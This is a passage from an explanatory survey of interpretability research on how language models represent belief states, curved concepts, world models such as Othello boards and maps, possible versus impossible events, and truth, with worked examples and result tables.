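A different theory comes from computational mechanics, which studies what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several states, and its current state determines the probabilities of the next symbol and the next state. The observer sees the symbols but not the states.

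One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps, writing 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen at random. Before seeing any symbols, an observer should give each step a 1/3 probability of being next. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The step that writes 0 can't have produced it. The step that writes 1 always produces a 1, so it contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to the probability of seeing this symbol. The random step produces a 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The total is 1/2. Dividing each contribution by this total gives a 2/3 probability that the symbol came from the step that writes 1, in which case the random step is next, and a 1/3 probability that it came from the random step, in which case the cycle starts again with 0. Revising probabilities this way is called Bayesian updating.

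| Symbols seen | Next step writes 0 | Next step writes 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities always add up to 1, so each row corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about the next step. Researchers call these points belief states, where "belief" means only a set of probabilities. Both before any symbol has appeared and after "1, 0", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two belief states differ and lead to different predictions later. The theory therefore implies that a good predictor will distinguish them, even if it is trained only to predict the next symbol.

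For another process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues worked out the pattern from the process and found it in the transformer's activations with a linear regression. When they shuffled which belief state went with which activation, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone hadn't created it. In a process where many belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities, distances between activations matched distances between belief states much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions.

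The prediction is impressive because nobody would have looked for a fractal without the theory. But the processes had only three to five states and two or three symbols, and the researchers had an exact description of how they worked, which nobody has for English. Shai and colleagues point out that realistic processes would have more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how.

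*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used training text closer to real language. A Gemma model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it with one of eight unrelated features, arranged in a ring. At each token, there was a small chance that the active feature would switch to one of its neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the active feature, and a linear readout identified it 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. Much of this ability came from recognising the features themselves, because a transformer trained on text where the active feature jumped at random did nearly as well.

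The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence. Their average activations formed a ring that fitted the true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, and the true order had no such advantage in the transformer trained on random jumps. The ring accounted for only 38% of the variation between the averages. Jerpelea's result suggests that a concept's geometry can depend on which states tend to follow one another, as we would expect from the circle of months.

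Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text. Of 13 candidate groups of features, 5 predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group, at least on some samples, while none of the 3 randomly assembled groups did. Only one candidate also gave good results when steered. Its corners seemed to stand for text in the first, second and third person, but the second-person corner was hard to recognise. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is much weaker than the evidence from toy processes.

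### Why straight-line steering has side effects

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained model Llama-3.2 a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations moved along a curve. Varying the standard deviation traced another curve, and the activations for different combinations of mean and standard deviation form a curved surface.

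They then tried to change the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by moving the activation along the straight line towards the average activation for 700. The mean reached 500, but the spread of the predictions became much too large. When they moved it along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

For example, if the curve is a quarter of a circle with a mean of 300 at (1, 0) and a mean of 700 at (0, 1), a mean of 500 is at (0.71, 0.71). The midpoint of the straight line between the two ends is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the curve, and a list with a mean of 500 would not put the model there. If the model treats this point as a blend of the two ends, its output would be expected to have a wide spread. An equal mixture of a distribution around 300 and one around 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. The model's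 actual output may not be exactly this mixture.

Something similar happened without steering. When the numbers in the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to recover. An ideal observer that assumed a single fixed distribution would have adjusted much more slowly. After 1,000 numbers around 300 and then 300 around 700, its estimate would be only about 392. An observer that expected occasional changes might behave more like the model. To predict the model's behaviour from theory, researchers would need to know what assumptions it had learned in training, and for a model trained on internet text they can only guess.

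Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the whole surface by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation, but the result didn't match the actual surface. Steering along a curve therefore works best where researchers have already measured it. Sarfati and colleagues note that the method will be harder to extend to ordinary language, where few concepts have obvious numerical values.

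### Whether curves contradict the linear hypothesis

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every feature lies along a single direction and the claim that an activation is a sum of a few active features. Circular representations contradict only the first. A model can add a weekday's two coordinates on the circle to the residual stream just as it adds any other feature, and a linear probe can read each coordinate.

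Engels and colleagues treat the circle as one feature with two dimensions, rather than as two features that would fit the original hypothesis, because its coordinates depend on each other. If a weekday's first coordinate is 1, its second has to be 0, and no rotation of the axes makes the two independent. By contrast, a place's latitude and longitude can be two features because they can vary more or less separately. Breeds of dog can also be separate features, because a dog usually has only one breed.

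Gurnee and colleagues think curves and lists of features can describe the same thing. The ten features for character counts reproduce the curve well, but an explanation that uses ten features and all their interactions is much longer than one that uses a curve and a rotation. But the researchers made little progress when they first looked for the mechanism with probes alone, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the features. A sensible approach is to search with features and then check whether a group of them forms a simpler shape.

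The recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in a vector's length are a more serious exception than the curves in language models, because no fixed set of directions separates the positions. It is unclear how common curves are in language models. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how likely they were to be truly multi-dimensional. The groups for days, months and years were all in the top 28, but the researchers couldn't interpret most of the other high-scoring groups. Nearly all the well-understood curves represent dates, numbers or positions, whose order researchers knew before they looked for the curves.

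## How far models encode space, rules and causes

A circular representation of the months mirrors a single relation, their order. A world model would mirror the parts and relations of a whole domain, and a language model would use it to predict what happens there. The language model might instead rely on a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in some cases. A driver who knows the map of Manhattan can work out a new route when a street is closed. A driver who has memorised hundreds of tips, such as "go east from Penn Station to reach the Empire State Building", may do equally well on most days but get lost when they have to take a detour.

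### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a disc's colour can change many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model almost always produced legal moves, even after unfamiliar sequences of moves. To test whether it tracked the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer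 got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. Probes with a hidden layer got over 25% wrong on an untrained copy of the model, so the probes weren't simply computing the board state on their own.

The researchers then edited the board by adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed, say, a black disc on a square that held a white one, and let the model continue. If five moves were legal on the edited board, they took the model's five highest-rated moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not changed the model's predictions. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could never occur in a legal game, so the model can't have memorised the right moves for it in training. In these cases, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

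Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white, which is what the earlier probes had tested for. The following table shows why a linear probe for colour fails as a result.

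| Player to move | Disc | Whose disc | Position along the "mine" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine | +1 |
| Black | white | theirs | −1 |
| White | black | theirs | −1 |
| White | white | mine | +1 |

Black discs are at +1 as often as at −1. If the model also has a direction for whose turn it is, with +1 for Black and −1 for White, the colour is the product of the two numbers. No weighted sum of them can give the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it.

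Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", compared with about 75% with colour labels. Adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer flipped a disc and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc even more reliably. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the same labels worked even for a one-layer transformer.

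The board pattern carries information that the model uses, and it can be wrong, so it meets the conditions for a representation. A failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board. However, even with 99.6% accuracy per square, only about 77% of boards would be right on all 64 squares if the errors were independent.

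In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They could match the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and different models learned similar features. The evidence that models learn to represent the board therefore doesn't depend on one small network. But like that earlier network, these models learned the board from lists of moves, not from ordinary text.

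### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent locations and dates. They gave Llama-2 the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and news stories, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date from these activations. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

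| Names | Example | What the probe read | Score on new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Caspian Sea | location | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | Fenway Park | location | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Borden Avenue Bridge | location | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Cleopatra | year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Stephen King's *It* | release date | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | (2010–2020) | publication date | 0.75 |

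Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that a linear readout captures most of the encoded information. Smaller models generally scored lower. *More than Correlation* (2023) also recovered the coordinates of cities from two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

But the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If a model represents only which country a place is in, a probe could still learn to output the latitude of central France for every French town and that of central Spain for every Spanish one. The resulting map would look good, although nothing in the model would encode that France is north of Spain.

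Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 50%. Leaving out the country raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They couldn't rule out that the model instead has a hierarchy of features for regions such as southern Europe. The evidence for dates is better, because leaving out all the historical figures who died in a given century barely raised the error.

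None of this shows that Llama-2 uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons with weights close to the probes' directions, whose activity varied with the location or date. They consider this very strong evidence of use, because training had set these weights without any location or date labels. The finding suggests that parts of the model read or write this information, but it doesn't show which answers depend on it. A better test would be to move the activation for "Paris" to Madrid's coordinates and check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring cities and the weather all changed to match.

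A model could acquire such a map simply from how often place names appear together in text, just as it acquires a circle of months. Earlier studies had recovered rough coordinates for well-known cities from these patterns. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed Gurnee and Tegmark's data and found a curve for release dates and a curved surface for US places in the smallest Llama-2 model. The reanalysis describes the map more precisely, but a clear shape needn't be useful to the model, as GPT-2's circle of weekdays shows. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the map is part of a larger model that Llama-2 uses for prediction.

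### Three claims about causes

Researchers who write that a model has learned something "causal" may mean any of the following:

- The model knows which events cause which, for example that ice cools a drink and fire heats it.
- The model has captured the process that generated its data, such as the rules of Othello or the law of gravity.
- An activation in the model causes its output, as when an edited disc changes the predicted moves.

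Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. BERT checks whether two sentences share words, and this check causes some of its answers, but sharing words doesn't make one sentence follow from another. The Othello edits show that activations cause the output and suggest that the model has captured some of the game's rules, but they don't test whether a model represents physical causes, such as fire melting ice. A model could complete "fire makes water" with "hot" because the phrase appeared often in its training data, without any working model of heat.

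### Likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

One way to study what a model encodes about causes is to test whether it distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used sentences about four kinds of event. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between a model's activations at the full stops of matching sentences. They then used the resulting direction to classify sentences from other datasets.

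The researchers compared judging sentences by the model's internal directions with judging them by the probability the model gives to their words, which earlier studies had found unreliable. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the internal directions matched or beat sentence probability, sometimes by a large margin. The new datasets included biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with wings, whereas the original impossible sentences had broken physical laws. They also included pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words, so no method can tell them apart by vocabulary alone. According to Neuroscience News' *How AI "Brain States" Decode Reality*, an account of the study from Brown University, the directions separated improbable from impossible events with about 85% accuracy.

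The models first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest. This distinction appeared in smaller models, in earlier layers and at earlier stages of training than the others did. The distinction between improbable and impossible events, which young children also find difficult, appeared last.

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the directions could predict how people would disagree. They scored each sentence along three of the directions and fitted a logistic regression to predict people's answers from these scores, leaving out the sentence they were predicting. The next table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B.

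| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The match is partly due to Lepori and colleagues fitting the regression to human answers. But another regression, fitted in the same way using sentence probabilities, barely distinguished a car from a cloud. The internal directions must therefore carry much more of the relevant information than sentence probabilities do. Averaged over models, the direction that separates improbable from probable events also correlated with people's ratings of how likely an event was.

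Lepori says the study gives some evidence that models encode "something like the causal constraints of the real world". This seems right if it means that models encode which events those constraints allow, but it doesn't follow that they encode the constraints themselves. A person who knows that fire can't chill a drink can usually also say what the fire would do to it, and the study didn't test whether models use knowledge of this kind to distinguish impossible events. The evidence that the directions affect what models write is also only preliminary. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing sentences that each violate a different physical principle, which would help show which kinds of impossibility the models represent.

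Tracking the current state of people and objects in a text is a related ability. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave two language models further training on synthetic language tasks and found that the models encoded the state of the described world at least weakly. Lepori and colleagues summarize later work as showing that language models encode the states of simple or abstract worlds reasonably well but have struggled with more complex ones. They add that a world model must represent the principles by which one state leads to another, as well as the states themselves.

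### A taxi model with an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can pass the two usual tests for a world model and still represent its domain very poorly. The tests are whether most of the model's next steps are legal and whether a probe can read the current state.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect Four to explain why making legal moves doesn't show that a program tracks the board. The game has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

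Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations, with two tests:

1. **Compression.** If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. Going north and then east may lead to the same corner as going east and then north. A driver with the same destination then has the same options either way.
2. **Distinction.** If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are possible from one but not from the other, and only after the right sequence.

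Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes with varying traffic, and some from random walks through the city.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Real differences found |
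|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys, but it rarely treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's own errors, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

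The faulty map made the shortest-route model poor at handling detours. It reached its destination by a valid route 99% of the time under normal conditions, but only 69% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when that chance was 50%. The model trained on varying traffic handled detours no better than the shortest-route model, despite training on about ten times as many journeys, so the variety of the routes probably mattered more than their number.

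Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello models from the original study. The model trained on random games passed, while the one trained on championship games failed on most pairs of openings that led to the same board and also failed when given unexpected moves. The two had looked similar on the older tests. Experts choose only a small fraction of the legal moves, so a model can predict their games fairly well without learning much about the rest of the board. The championship collection was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games, which may explain some of the difference.

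Language models trained on ordinary text did badly too. The researchers gave them clues about where three people were sitting. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" each allow only the same arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either set of clues. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time, and the best model did so 53% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The gap between solving the puzzle and treating equivalent clues alike is still a good reason to test newer models for consistency as well as accuracy.

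### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a model takes from its training into a new task. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the next position almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Newton later explained these orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, and he could use the same law for many other problems.

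To see whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, although a model that already represented the masses and distances should have needed few examples. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found a different formula each time, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

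In a similar test with Othello, they assigned each board a random label, trained the model on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did so about 70% of the time, no more often than one not trained on Othello. When they trained models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to group boards by their legal moves, which are all they need to predict the next move.

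This result is compatible with the Othello edits because the experiments test different things. The edits show that a model's internal pattern for the board affects the moves it predicts, while the later experiment shows that a model doesn't automatically rely on that pattern when it learns a new task. Poor transfer is weaker evidence about what the model represented beforehand, because further training changes the model, and the model may learn an easier cue from a small set of examples. Poor transfer still matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use such a model for scientific discovery.

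Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed for avoidable reasons. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the model started with no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found only a rough map of space in the trained model's token vectors, and a model can't work out gravity without accurate distances. They gave their own transformers coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

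What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could attend to. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly but recovered the force less precisely. With only two, the probe recovered the force more precisely than the shape and orientation.

A simple calculation shows why. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly

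next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1. With a time step of 0.2, its previous position is (0.980, −0.199) and its current one is (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A model given only two positions has to compute this pull to predict the next one accurately, whereas a model given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

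The transformers that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because they were less sensitive to noise. So a model in which researchers fail to find Newton's law may still have a different, orderly description of the same motion, rather than only a jumble of heuristics. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, so they didn't show that the transformers calculate with the forces or the ellipses. Their setup was also simpler than the original, and they had to know which quantities to look for.

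### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the assumption that larger models form better representations, and proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if information that belongs together is split into separate pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, a model might have separate mechanisms for adding one to a number of apples and adding one to a year, and changing the mechanism for years might also affect how it writes about history.

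Such faults may not show up in ordinary tests. Two representations can give the same results on the data a model normally receives but different results after an intervention (*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, 2025). If a model has several mechanisms for adding 1 and they all work, it answers correctly. The fault would appear only when researchers changed one mechanism and found that the others didn't change with it, or when the model met a case that none of them covered.

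The hypothesis fits some of the evidence well. The taxi models often treated one intersection as several different ones, and the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome left it out of answers about towers in Rome. But the hypothesis describes a tendency and doesn't measure how fractured a particular language model is. There are also clear counterexamples. The Llama model that adds months uses the same 28 neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so at least this part of its arithmetic is shared. The argument is therefore a good reason to test whether a representation is unified rather than assume that it isn't.

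### Telling a world model from heuristics

No single test is enough, because each kind has an obvious weakness. A probe may find information that the model ignores, and a model can produce legal moves without tracking the state. Poor transfer to a new task may be the fault of the further training. The best approach is to choose a definite account of the state, such as the board or the driver's location, and derive predictions that a rival set of heuristics wouldn't make. For the taxi model, researchers could proceed as follows:

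1. They bring the model to the same intersection by several routes, some of them unlike its training routes, and check that it allows the same onward journeys.
2. They find the pattern for the driver's location and replace it with the pattern for another intersection. The model's next turns, its route to the destination and its estimate of the distance should all change to fit the new location.
3. They close a street. A model with a map should find a way round after learning of the closure once, whereas a model with memorised routes would need new examples for each journey.
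4. They repeat the tests on an untrained model and compare the results with those of a simple program that uses the suspected heuristics.

The second step is the most informative. A single rule of thumb could explain one changed output, but correct changes in many different outputs are hard to explain unless those outputs depend on a common representation. The Othello edits come close to showing such changes, since flipping a disc changes the legality of several moves at once. Nobody has shown anything as clear for Llama-2's map of the world. Researchers should also compare rival accounts of the state where they can, as Liu and colleagues did with forces and ellipses.

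The difference between a world model and a set of heuristics is largely one of degree. The random-walk taxi model found all the real differences between states but recognised the same state only half the time, so it is more map-like in one respect than in the other. Beckmann and Queloz argue that one model can contain both kinds of mechanism. The Othello transformer, for instance, seems to use a shortcut late in the game. But when Nanda and colleagues edited its representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, the predicted moves changed to match, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

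A claim that a model "has a world model" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the conditions under which it holds. It is more useful to know that one taxi model can cope when half its turns go wrong, while another often gets lost when only one in a hundred does.

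## Whether anything inside a model works like a belief

The Othello model keeps track of a board, but its task never requires it to tell true statements from false ones. A model trained on ordinary text may need to, because knowing what is true often helps predict what people will write. Researchers have therefore looked for what *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) calls an internal representation of truth, which would be a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag when it works out what to write. If a model had one, we could reasonably say it believed the sentences it tagged as true.

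### Probes for truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell took the most direct approach in 2023, recording a model's activations on about 6,000 true and false statements across six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a LLaMA model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Using activations from one late layer, their classifiers correctly labeled 82% of statements about science and 77% of statements about companies.

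This method needs labels, which people can supply only for statements whose truth they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had proposed a method that needs none, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Researchers answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations.
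2. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word.
3. They train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises the sum of two penalties.

The penalties are:

- consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

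The consistency term in the CCS loss is zero when the probabilities that the probe gives a statement and its negation add up to 1. The confidence term is needed because the probe could otherwise give 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards certain answers.

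### Probabilities that do not add up

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.3. Someone with both degrees of belief would think it fair to pay 80 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if Paris is in France, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. If they bought both bets, they would lose 30 cents, because exactly one of them will pay.

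The two numbers add up to 1.3, so they can't both be a coherent believer's degrees of belief. The model may have no settled view, or the probe may be responding to something other than truth. For example, if the probe partly detects that "Paris" and "France" often appear together, it will give both sentences too high a probability. Dividing each number by 1.3 gives 0.62 and 0.38, which add up to 1, but this doesn't fix whatever made the original numbers inconsistent.

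Unfortunately, probabilities that add up to 1 are weak evidence of belief. The table shows the CCS penalties for several pairs of outputs.

| Statement | Negation | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Training pushes the probe towards the last row even when the model is unsure, so the probe's outputs can't be the model's degrees of belief. A probe could also reach the last row by giving 0.99 to every sentence without "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with it. That probe would have almost no penalty, but it would be right only half the time.

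When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on plain sentences and their negations, the probes largely learned to detect negation instead of truth. The training penalties were tiny, but accuracy was only 50–57%. In the last layer, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each kind were true, so subtracting each group's average activation hadn't hidden the negations.

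Hiding the differences in wording more effectively would not solve the whole problem. If there is a 70% chance that a claim is both true and commonly believed, there is a 30% chance that it is false or not commonly believed, and these also add up to 1. So a probe for "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as a probe for truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that once researchers have removed the difference in wording, the next most prominent difference between the two versions may still not reflect the model's knowledge.

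### Why "not" misled the probes

Labelled training data didn't prevent the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested their reconstruction of Azaria and Mitchell's method on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In one layer, accuracy was 82% on scientific statements but 37% on their negations. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the scientific negations only to 57%.

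An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe was tracking something that negation reverses. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this could be how closely two things are associated:

| Sentence | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
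| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

A probe for association would classify the first two sentences correctly and the last two incorrectly. Training on both kinds of sentence removes this shortcut.

Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2 models on simple, uncontroversial statements. Using patching, they found that activations at the end of a statement strongly affected whether the model labeled it true or false. When they plotted these activations, true and false statements formed separate groups. The separation didn't just reflect how probable the text was, because false negated statements about cities tended to be more probable than true ones. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" was France.

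The direction from false to true often matched across topics. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark also changed activations to make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa. Directions computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements affected the output more than directions from other probing methods.

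In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that how well truth probes handle negation depends on the layer. They trained a probe on plain statements about cities at each layer of a 32-layer Llama model. In layers 4–10, the probes classified nearly all plain statements correctly and nearly all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, they worked well on both.

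In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that models need two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each direction explained. In layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing.

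Probes showed other limits on harder statements. One task used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Poulis and colleagues scored probes by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, but one trained on the same task with two cities scored only 0.57. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the truth direction almost completely. The models were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

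### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model succeeds. We can test this only on settled questions, so a probe may find "accepted by scientists" instead of "true".
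- **Coherence.** A statement and its negation should get opposite values, and rephrasing shouldn't matter. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value. The representation should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- **Uniformity.** The same method should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. This lets people read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth themselves.
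- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. If researchers push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

For an accurate internal representation to count as a belief, the model must also use it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing what he says, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them when he buys shares. Similarly, the correct answers a probe extracts from a model may play no part in what the model does.

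Uniformity is the most debatable standard. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it partly concerns what is useful to people who study models. A model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about arithmetic in another would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of belief. But if every new subject needed its own labelled examples, a probe would be useless for the questions we most want to ask.

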